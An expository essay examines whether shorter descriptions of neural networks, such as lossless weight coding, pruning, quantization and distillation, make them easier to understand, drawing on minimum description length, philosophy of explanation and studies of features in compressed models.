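# Compression versus comprehension: when a short description of a neural network explains it and when it does not

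## What counts as a short description, and what as an explanation?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets these numbers automatically, through many small corrections that reduce the network's errors on example data. Model compression researchers look for ways to store or run the trained network in less space, while interpretability researchers try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. These aims differ, though they sound alike because scientists have long preferred the shorter of two theories that fit the facts equally well. Running a zip program on a weight file, for example, makes the file smaller but doesn't help anyone understand the network.

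*ZipNN* (Hershcovitch, Wood and colleagues, 2024) describes a compressor for weight files that shrinks typical language models by about a third without altering any weights. Nearly all of the saving comes from the number format. Most new models store each weight in BF16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and seven for the fraction (its exact value within that range). Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but only about 40 occurred in the language models examined, and twelve of those covered almost 99.9% of the weights. A code with short labels for the common exponents therefore shrinks the exponents, which make up half of the file, to about a third of their size. To check that the order of the weights played no part, the team shuffled them at random and compressed the exponents again, and the compression ratio changed by no more than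 0.05%.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) shuffled the values within each array of a small image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 8%, slightly worse than guessing among its ten classes. This kind of compressor saves about as much space on the shuffled network as on the working one, so the regularity it exploits has nothing to do with what the network does.

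### Weights, activations, features and circuits

A typical network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. With inputs 3 and 5 and weights 2 and −1, the sum is 1. The units' outputs are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with the input.

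A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a language model that may extract "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" from the word "dog". A feature generally corresponds to a pattern of activation across many units rather than to a single unit, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Researchers explain this with the superposition hypothesis. As *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) summarises it, networks represent more features than they have units by letting the patterns overlap. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out one behaviour.

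A neural network's weight file lists numbers and their places, but no features or circuits. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that after training anyone may inspect every weight and activation. This description is complete, yet "besides gesturing to a network's weights and elementary operations", they write, nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability, attribute this gap to the fact that people specify how a model learns but leave what it learns to training. Similarly, a compiled program contains all its machine instructions and runs, but a programmer who wants to know how it works will ask for the source code.

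People cannot hold 100,000 numbers in mind, but a language model given all of a network's weights can also misread what they mean. Ahmed gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers as plain text, about 125,000 numbers each, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Its local arithmetic was good, and it correctly inferred from statistics in one file that training had stopped after about three updates. But the meanings it assigned were often wrong. It mistook a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs. When Ahmed rearranged the ten outputs of another network, the model still picked out the four that belonged together, which were vehicles, but it misidentified every pair of classes it tried to interpret.

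An earlier report by Takehi and colleagues suggests the opposite. As Ahmed recounts it, GPT-6 Astra named the game that a small network had learned to play, and raised a language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by rewriting 0.016% of that model's weights. The prompt in the game experiment stated what each input stood for, information that Ahmed's prompts withheld. Ahmed also tested a different model, mostly in single runs. It is therefore unsettled whether a machine can read meanings off raw weights, and no person has done so for a network of substantial size.

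### Length, codes and decoders

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code. The decoder is the procedure that turns the description back into the object, plus any background knowledge the procedure relies on.

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares strings of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001 over and over, and a one-line program prints it. Another records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself will do. The length of the shortest program that outputs an object is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, K. It depends on the programming language, though within limits. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string D,

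|K_A(D) − K_B(D)| ≤ c.

The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can outweigh everything else for short ones, including any account brief enough for a person to remember. Kolmogorov complexity is also impractical to use directly because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. In practice, researchers use more limited codes whose lengths they can compute.

The decoder's contribution is easy to underrate. In an experiment in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small language model drafts an answer, asks a more capable model yes/no questions, and revises its draft using the one-bit replies. Ten bits or fewer closed 23 to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier benchmarks, and 7 to 38% on harder ones. Ten bits can distinguish only 1,024 messages, so nearly everything in the improved answer came from what the small model, here the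 decoder, already contained.

The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns length into a rule for choosing among hypotheses. Given data D, prefer the hypothesis M that makes the total

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

as small as possible. L(M) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | M) is the length of the data encoded with its help, which comes down to the cost of listing its errors. Grünwald's example is a table of heights and the times that an object takes to fall from them. A quadratic formula costs a few coefficients and leaves small deviations to record. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves none, but it needs as many coefficients as there are points. Grünwald also warns that the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so L(M) has no definite value until someone fixes the code.

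The formula applies to neural networks in two ways. In the first, the network is the hypothesis and its training examples are the data. In the second, a proposed explanation is the hypothesis and the network's behaviour is the data, so L(M) is the length of the explanation and L(D | M) is the length of the corrections needed where it goes wrong. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*.

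Zip compression is lossless, so the restored network gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but this requirement limits how much space it can save. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, estimate that a BF16 weight carries 11 to 12 bits of information in its 16 bits. Bravo, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *NeuralZip*, find the redundancy in the exponent, whose eight bits hold only 2.7 to 3.4 bits of information. These estimates treat each weight separately, and patterns across many weights could in principle allow a shorter code. Bravo and colleagues looked for such patterns among neighbouring exponents and saved at most 0.43 bits per exponent.

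Larger savings usually require lossy compression, which permanently discards some information. Pruning sets some weights to zero, usually with retraining. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher.

### A network of 1,000 weights

Take a network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, or 16,000 bits in all, and keep only 100 of the weights. Their values take 1,600 bits. The decoder also has to know where they belong. A yes/no flag for each of the 1,000 places would cost 1,000 bits. It is cheaper to number every possible choice of 100 places out of 1,000 and to send only the number of the right choice, which takes

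log₂ (1000 choose 100) ≈ 464 bits.

*Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses the same formula for the number of bits needed to pick out d items from m. The description is now about 2,064 bits long, 87% shorter than before.

Nothing in the 2,064 bits indicates what any connection responds to or what it is for. If connection 417 had the weight −0.83 before compression, it still has that weight afterwards. The shorter code for the positions is also harder to read. With flags, a reader could see which connections survive, but the single 464-bit number has to be decoded first.

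Pruning is lossy, so a fair comparison has to include the errors. Suppose the original network answers yes or no on 10,000 inputs and the pruned one disagrees with it on 100 of them. Identifying those 100 inputs, by the same numbering of choices, takes about 803 bits. The total L(M) + L(D | M) is then about 2,867 bits, compared with 16,000 for the full network, which needs no corrections, and 10,000 for a plain list of the answers. Under MDL, the pruned network is better by a wide margin, but its shorter description doesn't help the reader understand how it decides.

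Counting weights instead of bits can change which description ranks as shorter. Quantizing all 1,000 weights to two bits each gives a description of 2,000 bits, which is slightly shorter than the pruned network's but uses ten times as many weights. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of entities an explanation posits, its description length in bits and its Kolmogorov complexity, since these may rank the same explanations differently.

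### What understanding a network requires

A link between brevity and understanding is still plausible. Lillicrap and Kording judge that humans could not understand the compressed networks of their day in any meaningful sense, but hold that compactness has so far been necessary for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, regard explanations as a particular kind of compression, but doubt that a zip file generally helps anyone understand its contents. Both pairs treat brevity as necessary but not sufficient. To find out what else an explanation needs, we have to define understanding without mentioning length.

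From here on, someone understands a network to the extent that they can predict its behaviour on new inputs without running it, say what would happen if someone changed one of its parts, and apply the account to related cases, such as another network trained on a similar task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes similar abilities in car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Philosophers may want to add other conditions, but these abilities can be tested, and a person can fail the tests. A feeling of insight is a worse guide, because people often believe they understand how a helicopter achieves lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken, as the same entry reports from psychological research.

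An explanation may need only behavioural faithfulness to pass the prediction test, meaning that it gives the same outputs as the network. To answer questions about altered parts, it needs explanatory faithfulness, meaning that its intermediate steps match the network's own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness by how closely the values that the explanation assigns at each layer match the network's activations there, over a given distribution of inputs.

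Suppose a network outputs whether a number below 1,000 is divisible by 9, and someone explains that it adds up the digits and checks the sum. This explanation matches the network's output on every input, but training may have produced something closer to a stored list of multiples. In that case, the explanation is faithful to the network's behaviour but wrong about its mechanism. Outputs for numbers below 1,000 can't reveal the mistake, but someone could discover it by searching the activations for the digit sum and failing to find it, or by applying the explanation to a larger network that handles longer numbers and had learned a similar list.

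Matching layer by layer may be too rigid a standard. Gauderis and colleagues observe that one computation can spread over several layers, and that designers can often make a network shallower or deeper without changing the function it computes. They instead ask that each component's explanation be detailed enough to reconstruct what the component does. This also excludes labels such as "a mathematical function", which are brief and true but uninformative.

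The weight file is at the other extreme. When run as a program, it reproduces every output and intermediate activation exactly, so no explanation could be more faithful in either sense. But it only lets a person run the network and observe it, which they could already do without an explanation.

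## Why might a shorter description explain more?

Someone who has a network's weight file has every detail of the network but may understand very little of it. A student who has memorised a proof can be in the same position. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) compares a logic teacher with students who have just crammed for an exam. The students may be able to recite a derivation of 20 or 30 steps that the teacher doesn't know by heart, but the teacher can work it out from some remembered basic facts, rules and rules of thumb. Wilkenfeld argues that understanding consists in having a small core of knowledge and the ability to expand it.

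Wilkenfeld defines understanding by comparing people. In a given context, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they have a shorter accurate representation of it and a process that generates more useful information from that representation. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, the fonts in a logic textbook are information about the book, but they aren't useful in a logic exam. Wilkenfeld measures length with the two-part sum from the minimum description length principle, L(M) + L(D | M).

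Under this definition, a zip file explains nothing to a human reader, because both the representation and the process have to be in the person's mind. Someone who memorised the bytes of a zipped weight file would have a shorter representation of the network, but they couldn't unzip it in their head. Even if they could, they would only recover a list of weights. Using a computer doesn't help either, since Wilkenfeld holds that a person who only knows which button starts a prediction program understands little. He also denies that every kind of compression improves understanding. A student might notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, remember a quick rule for that run and learn the rest by rote. This saves some memory but doesn't improve the student's understanding of the proof.

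Wilkenfeld's other main example is Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A few principles about supply and demand let an ordinary reader work out what will probably happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast. Most of Smith's ideas were already in circulation, so the gain came largely from describing familiar things better. An explanation of a neural network would also have to give a better description of what is already available, because anyone can already inspect all the weights.

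### From planetary tables to Newton's laws

Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity, complexity and irreducibility*, argues that comprehension is compression. On this view, a scientific theory is a computer program that calculates observations, and the best theory is the smallest such program. Chaitin traces the idea to Leibniz, who noted in 1686 that events that follow an extremely complex rule are taken to be irregular. If a law could be as complicated as the facts it covers, any set of facts would obey some law, so calling facts lawful would mean nothing.

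Kepler's laws make it possible to record planetary observations in far fewer bits. Suppose an astronomer measures two angles for each of five planets every night for 20 years, producing about 73,000 angles. Measured to the nearest sixtieth of a degree, each angle has 21,600 possible values and takes 15 bits, so the whole table takes about 1,095,000 bits. Kepler's laws describe each orbit as an ellipse and specify how the planet's speed varies along it, so six numbers are enough to determine where a planet will be at any time. The description must also include Earth's orbit because the astronomer observes from a moving planet. At 20 bits per number, the six orbits take 720 bits. If the laws and the instructions for using them take 10,000 bits, and the remaining errors take two bits per angle, the total is about 157,000 bits. This is a seventh of the original table, and more than nine tenths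 of it records the errors. The laws also give the planets' positions on nights when no one observed them.

Newton's laws would compress this table alone little or no better than Kepler's laws do. They also require the masses of the bodies and far more calculation to work out the positions. Their advantage appears when the data also include moons, comets, tides and falling objects. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) point out in *Why We Care About Understanding* that Kepler's laws compress planetary positions well but leave these other observations as surprising as before, whereas Newton's laws compress them all together.

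Philosophers of science have described this kind of gain without counting bits. In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), Friedman argues that science increases understanding by reducing the number of laws that people have to accept independently. Independence matters because anyone can turn two laws into one by joining them with "and". In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Kitcher develops the related view that science explains by using the same few patterns of argument to derive many conclusions. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. One Newtonian pattern, which works for planets, comets and cannonballs, is to list the forces on a body, put them into the law of motion and solve for the path.

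Compression can also shorten a description without explaining its subject. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a stenographer who rewrites Tycho Brahe's planetary tables, from which Kepler worked, in shorthand. The book becomes much shorter, but the stenographer can't predict where Venus will be next month, because shorthand exploits regularities in the notation, not the regularities in planetary motion that Kepler's laws describe. Hershcovitch and colleagues' weight-file compressor is similar, since it exploits only the way computers write numbers.

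### Compression among the explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this tradition to interpretability. They accept Wilkenfeld's link between compression and comprehension but treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Their list draws on Bayesian statistics, the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Carl Hempel, and the physicist David Deutsch.

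| Virtue | An explanation has it to the extent that |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | the known data are probable if the explanation is true |
| Precision | its predictions are narrow, so that many possible results would contradict it |
| Prior probability | it is plausible given background theory |
| Descriptiveness | it fits each observation taken singly |
| Co-explanation | it accounts for observations jointly better than one at a time |
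| Power | its predictions about single observations are narrow |
| Unification | it connects observations that seemed unrelated |
| Consistency | it contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | it posits few entities, takes few bits, or has a short generating program |
| Fruitfulness | it succeeds on data that were unavailable when someone devised it |
| Falsifiability | it yields clear predictions that a test could refute |
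| Being hard to vary | small changes to it make it worse |
| Lawfulness | it appeals to general laws or principles |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. They also require any explanation in mechanistic interpretability to describe real parts of the model and trace a causal chain step by step.

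The mathematics behind the list gives compression a larger role than the single entry for simplicity suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation E hard to vary if no small edit to it can raise the quantity

log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the complexity of the explanation. With logarithms to base 2 and k(E) in bits, this is the two-part total L(M) + L(D | M) with its sign reversed. An explanation is then hard to vary when no small edit makes the total description shorter. Their formula for co-explanation likewise gives the number of bits saved by encoding the observations together instead of separately.

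Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the list of criteria to the full record of a network's calculation on an input. This record is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, and it traces every causal step. But it isn't simple, it treats each input separately, and it predicts nothing new. It is also easy to vary, because slightly changing a single weight usually leaves the network's performance unchanged. Conspiracy theories, by contrast, connect an abnormal number of facts through hidden common causes, according to an analysis by Wojtowicz and DeDeo that they cite. However, each piece of contrary evidence needs another ad hoc addition, which makes the theory longer.

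### Necessary, sufficient or a by-product?

Wilkenfeld holds that understanding is compression that a person can use. Queloz and Beckmann regard compression as a by-product of understanding, a "representational shadow". They define understanding as having a mental model of how the parts of a subject are connected, one that makes data about the subject easier to predict and compress. The link between prediction and compression comes from information theory, in which an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record. If a network gives 10,000 yes/no answers and a person can predict each with 90% reliability, those predictions can be used to record the answers in about 4,690 bits instead of 10,000. So anyone who passes the prediction test for understanding can, in principle, shorten the record of the network's behaviour.

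This argument shows that L(D | M) will be small, but it puts no limit on L(M). What the person knows about the network could itself be enormous. Queloz and Beckmann keep the two lengths apart in the quantity that, on their account, people try to minimise when they form a mental model:

L(D_future | M) + λ L(M).

The number λ sets how much weight a model's brevity gets relative to its predictive accuracy. People learn from past data, and a short model is less likely to fit accidents of those data that will not recur. Queloz and Beckmann add that people have limited memories, need to show others that they are competent, and have to teach what they know, all of which favour models with a few statable principles. Training a network for predictive accuracy alone imposes no such demands, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to produce "opaque understanding", meaning good predictions from a model too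 complicated to communicate. On this account, a network can compress its data very well and still be hard to interpret.

Some kinds of human understanding also seem to lack a short form. A chess grandmaster or a wise judge may handle new cases well without being able to state any principles. Queloz and Beckmann reply that success on new cases is evidence of compression, since nobody could have stored those cases in advance. This supports the claim that the grandmaster has compressed the data, but it doesn't show that the resulting model is short. A model also doesn't explain anything to other people if its owner can't put it into words.

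Wilkenfeld considers a simpler case, in which his six-year-old daughter understands why he came home late when he tells her that a meeting ran long. That sentence seems to contain nothing to unpack. He replies that the definition only ranks people by how well they understand something. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, can infer more from the same sentence and so understands the lateness better. This reply protects the definition but leaves open whether a little understanding might require no compression.

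Whether compression is sufficient for understanding depends partly on which data someone wants to compress. Wilkenfeld discusses 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial fits them more closely, and he accepts that it gives more understanding of those points if nothing else matters, but it would predict the next point badly. If understanding includes prediction on new inputs, as it does under the definition in the previous section, then D has to include future data.

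*Compressing Graphs* (Morales Carbonell, 2023) gives another reason why the shortest description may not be the best. It models what a person understands as a graph, a set of points joined by lines that stand for causal, logical or other relations. For example, a graph might have four points, a, b, c and d, with lines joining a to b, a to c, b to c and c to d. One can describe it by listing the four lines, or by saying that every point is joined to every other except for the pairs a–d and b–d. The general statement corresponds to M and the two exceptions to D | M. The saving in length is tiny here but can be large in a big graph.

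The format also affects how easily someone can use the graph. A grid with a yes or no for every pair of points is large, but it shows at a glance whether two points are connected. A list of each point's neighbours is usually much shorter, but checking a particular pair takes longer. Morales Carbonell concludes that a more compressed graph may be worse for some tasks, and that a good summary keeps only the features that matter for its intended use.

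### Shadows and strokes

Any account that ties explanation to economy has difficulty with the example of a flagpole and its shadow. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. A single formula relates the pole's height, the sun's angle and the shadow's length, and any two of these determine the third. The formula is equally short in either direction, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. Barnes (1992) argues that Kitcher's theory can't account for this asymmetry, and that the unifying power of an argument pattern is therefore not enough to determine whether an argument is explanatory.

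Wilkenfeld replies that not all understanding is about causes. Someone may understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mainly through the war that followed it. He grants that an answer to a "why" question may have to mention causes, but only because such a question is about causes. His reply helps little with neural networks, where people want to know what would happen if they changed a part. Two activations may rise and fall together even though only one affects the output, and a short formula could predict the output from either.

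A defender of compression can make a stronger case by including experiments in the data. Suppose the records include what happened when someone shone a lamp on the shadow and when someone sawed a metre off the pole. A theory in which the shadow determines the pole's height will then make errors, and listing them will make the total description longer. We can therefore use description length to identify the right theory, but only after someone has done the experiments.

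Paul Humphreys raised a different objection in 1993. He argued that a system of logic with one connective and one axiom is more unified than the ordinary systems but harder to understand. Logic usually uses several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if", but all of them can be defined from the Sheffer stroke, A ↑ B, which means "not both A and B". In 1917 Jean Nicod used the stroke to reduce the axioms of propositional logic to one. In this notation "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and "A if and only if B", built up in the same way, grows from three symbols to 23, not counting brackets.

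Wilkenfeld answers that most people who use the stroke system memorise rather than compress. He recalls a fellow graduate student who learned a long proof about such a system by heart and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. Queloz and Beckmann answer that the stroke shortens M, the list of basic symbols, but lengthens D | M, the arguments written with them, so it makes everyday reasoning longer overall. They add that the reduction does teach something to people who study logic itself.

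Their point about length holds for arguments written out in full, but a good compressor would remove most of the difference. The extra symbols follow a fixed pattern, so a program could define the usual connectives once, in a few dozen symbols, and store every later argument at about its length in the usual notation. Over a large collection of arguments, the two notations would take nearly the same number of bits. The longer notation is much harder to read because a person can't undo the pattern in their head.

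### Length for a particular reader

The best way to defend the view that understanding is compression is probably to measure a description's length relative to what the reader already knows and can compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the length of an explanation relative to a background theory. For example, a reader who knows arithmetic needs only one sentence to learn that a network adds up the digits of a number and checks whether the sum is divisible by 9. For a reader who doesn't know what a digit is, the description's length also includes the several lessons needed to understand that sentence.

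A person could learn how unzipping works and still be unable to unzip a large file by hand. To use the pruned network from the previous section by hand, a reader would first have to decode the positions of its 100 remaining weights, then do up to 100 multiplications for each input, so checking 10,000 inputs could take a million multiplications. Chaitin deliberately ignores how long a program runs, so his measure of a theory's length excludes this work, but a measure meant for human readers would have to include it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a related virtue, that a reader should be able to retrieve one part of an explanation without working through all of it.

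Length can depend on the reader without making understanding a matter of taste, because others can check what a reader knows and how many steps they can carry out. Carl Hempel had a similar worry about tying scientific explanation to understanding, since a bad explanation can leave people feeling satisfied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Friedman replied that knowledge has a psychological side too, because it involves belief, yet few people conclude that it is merely subjective.

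The defence risks becoming true by definition. If researchers find out which explanations people grasp and then call those the short ones, no result could count against the claim that shorter is clearer. To avoid this, they would have to first specify the reader's vocabulary and the number of steps allowed, then rank the explanations by length, and then test whether people given the shorter ones predict the network's behaviour better.

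## Do pruning, quantization and distillation make a network easier to understand?

Studies that compare a network before and after compression mostly use automatic scores instead of human readers. One score counts the units that respond to a recognisable concept, and another checks whether a tool for finding features still works. None of these scores tests all three abilities that make up understanding: predicting the network's behaviour, predicting the effect of changing a part, and applying an explanation of the network to related cases.

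### Lossless coding

*70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) presents DFloat11, a lossless format that makes language-model weights about 30% smaller. It reduces the memory needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, from 812 to 551 gigabytes, so the model fits on one server with eight graphics processors instead of two servers.

Like Hershcovitch and colleagues' compressor, DFloat11 saves space by giving common exponents short labels. It chooses the labels by Huffman coding. Suppose only four exponents occur, in 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the weights. The labels 0, 10, 110 and 111 then take 1.75 bits on average, compared with two bits for labels of equal length.

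The shorter file is harder to read than the original. Each weight's position is easy to calculate when every weight takes 16 bits, but because the labels vary in length, a reader has to decode everything before a weight or consult an index to find it. DFloat11 includes such an index so that a graphics processor can decode many stretches of the file at once. The processor can't calculate with the coded weights, so it restores each block of the network to the original format just before using it and then deletes the restored copy. Anyone studying the weights would also have to restore them first.

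### Pruning image classifiers

Pruning might help more, because it removes connections that a reader would otherwise have to consider. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019), the first direct test, considered three possibilities. Removing superfluous weights might expose a simpler underlying function, obscure the network's concepts by forcing it to pack them together more tightly, or make no difference.

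ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then pruned in rounds. Each round removed the 20% of weights closest to zero, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. After eight rounds, 16.8% of the weights (0.8⁸) remained, and the network was still as accurate as the original. With 10% remaining, accuracy was about one percentage point lower, and it fell faster with further pruning.

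Frankle and Bau scored the units by network dissection, which uses images whose pixels people have labelled with colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method marks the places where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then divides the area where these places overlap with a given label, such as "dog", by the total area that the two cover together. If the result is above 0.05, the unit counts as a detector of that concept. This threshold is low, since if the method marks 1,000 pixels for a unit and 1,000 pixels carry the label, an overlap of 96 pixels is enough.

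They applied this test to 2,048 units in the later layers and repeated the experiment from three random starting points. The number of interpretable units stayed flat until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then declined gradually along with accuracy. The unneeded weights were therefore not obscuring any concepts that this method could have detected.

Although the total stayed steady, many individual units changed. After pruning had removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the original network were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. Together, these figures imply that only about 56% of the labels given to the original units would still apply.

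A count of interpretable units also leaves out much of what an explanation needs. It excludes features that the network represents as patterns across many units, and it doesn't show how units work together. A unit could be labeled a dog detector even if the network didn't use it to classify dogs. Pruning does leave fewer connections to trace, which the count doesn't measure, but 16.8% of ResNet-50's weights is still more than four million. This is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's doubt that people could understand the compressed networks of their day.

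Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, used a measure closer to the prediction test. They pruned another image classifier, GoogLeNet, by removing single weights, whole filters or input channels, and then calculated its Mechanistic Interpretability Score. This score estimates how easily an observer could use the images that activate a unit most strongly and most weakly to tell which other images will activate it. The estimate is based on how similar the other images are to those examples. The score had almost no correlation (0.092) with the share of weights removed.

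Some pruned networks that had not been retrained scored highly despite being only about 0.1% accurate, which is no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Von Rad and Seuffert point out that these results are compatible, because an observer can easily predict when a unit that responds to red will be active, even if the network classifies almost nothing correctly. It is more puzzling that the output units scored poorly in every network. Each of these units stands for one named class, so their behaviour should be among the easiest to predict. This casts doubt on whether the score measures what it is meant to.

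The most favourable results for pruning come from Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* They studied attribution maps, which highlight the pixels estimated to have most influenced a classification. They pruned four image classifiers in steps and measured how much of each map fell inside outlines that people had drawn around the objects. Pruning generally lowered these map scores, but ResNet18 improved in both accuracy and map scores after losing 15% of its weights, as did ResNet50 after losing 25.8%. One of the two vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, showed no such "sweet spot", and the other showed only a partial one.

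These improvements are hard to interpret because a map scores well for highlighting the object, whether or not the network relied on the object. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and score badly. The maps can still help diagnose mistakes. ResNet50 classified a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, as a sturgeon before pruning, as a chameleon after some pruning and as a Komodo dragon after more. Over the same steps, the highlighted areas shifted towards scaly skin and the pattern of a net, which may explain the reptile labels.

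All these networks were trained with all their connections and pruned afterward, so the results may not hold for networks trained to be sparse from the start.

### Features in pruned and quantized language models

Researchers often look for features in language models with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Ideally each entry corresponds to one feature, whereas a single unit in the language model can take part in many patterns.

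Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a lot of compute, so it would help to reuse one after pruning the network. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set half of the main weights in two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, to zero. SAEs trained on the original models worked almost as well on the pruned models as SAEs trained on the pruned models themselves. A reader could therefore reuse most of an existing dictionary of features. But pruning didn't shorten the dictionary, so the reader would still have as much to learn.

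How well a dictionary transfers depends on which weights pruning removes. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Another method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. For example, magnitude pruning would remove a weight of 0.1 before a weight of 1. But if the smaller weight usually receives an input of 50 and the larger one an input of 0.01, the smaller contributes about 5 and the larger only 0.01, so Wanda would remove the weight of 1 first.

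Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain the difference with a quantity they call perturbation energy:

ε² = E[‖ΔW x‖²].

Here x is the input to a layer, ΔW is the change that pruning makes to the layer's weights, and E is the average over inputs. The formula gives the average squared change in the layer's output. A larger ε² raises the upper limit on how much worse the SAE can become at reconstructing activations. Magnitude pruning ignores x and so tends to cause more damage than Wanda at the same sparsity. The middle layers were the most sensitive under every method the team tried. The team also warns that 5% of the dictionary entries can behave incorrectly even when the overall reconstruction score is 0.99.

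A different approach is to train a new SAE on the pruned network and look for features that match those in the original network's SAE. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) did this for three small language models in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. Rarely active features seemed to survive best. When magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features had a match in the new SAE, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. The team suggests that frequent features are more vulnerable because they depend on weights that many features share.

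The random starting values of the SAEs may explain part of this pattern. When Borobia and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same network from different starting values, fewer than 4% of the entries matched. But they appear to have used the same starting values for both SAEs when comparing original and pruned networks. An entry that is rarely active changes little in training, so it may match because it has stayed near its starting point in both SAEs.

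Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features mattered more. They switched off, one at a time, the 100 features with the closest matches and the 100 with the poorest. Both groups affected the model's output about equally, so pruning had not picked out the features that a reader would most need to know about.

In one of their results, pruning made the activations of Gemma 3 1B easier to describe, but the model had largely stopped working, so this is weak evidence that pruning simplifies a network. The SAE failed to reproduce 36.7% of the variation in the original model's activations. After Wanda had removed 60% of the weights, a new SAE missed only 24.1%. But the model's perplexity, a measure of its average error in predicting the next word, had risen from 64 to more than 110,000. A model that always gave equal probability to 64 words, including the right one, would have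 a perplexity of 64. In Llama 3.2 1B, heavy magnitude pruning made the activations harder to describe.

Quantization only makes the weights less precise and keeps every connection, so the reader has just as many connections to trace as before. Suppose the largest weight leading into a unit is 0.7 and each weight gets four bits. The simplest method divides the range from 0 to 0.7 into seven steps of 0.1, does the same for negative values, and rounds each weight to the nearest step, so 0.437 becomes 0.4.

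Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied this method to the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. Duan used the original model's SAE throughout, which removes the problem of random starting values. A feature counted as surviving if its activations on the same text before and after quantization had a correlation above 0.9.

| Bits per weight | Pythia: features surviving | Pythia: change in perplexity | Gemma: features surviving | Gemma: change in perplexity |
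|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At seven bits, Pythia's perplexity rose by only 2.3%, while 13.7% of its features fell below the threshold. This is cleaner evidence than the seven-bit Gemma result that Duan emphasises, in which perplexity improved although almost a fifth of the features fell below the threshold. Gemma's perplexity before quantization was 459, and still 46 when Duan gave the model more context, so high that a small improvement means little.

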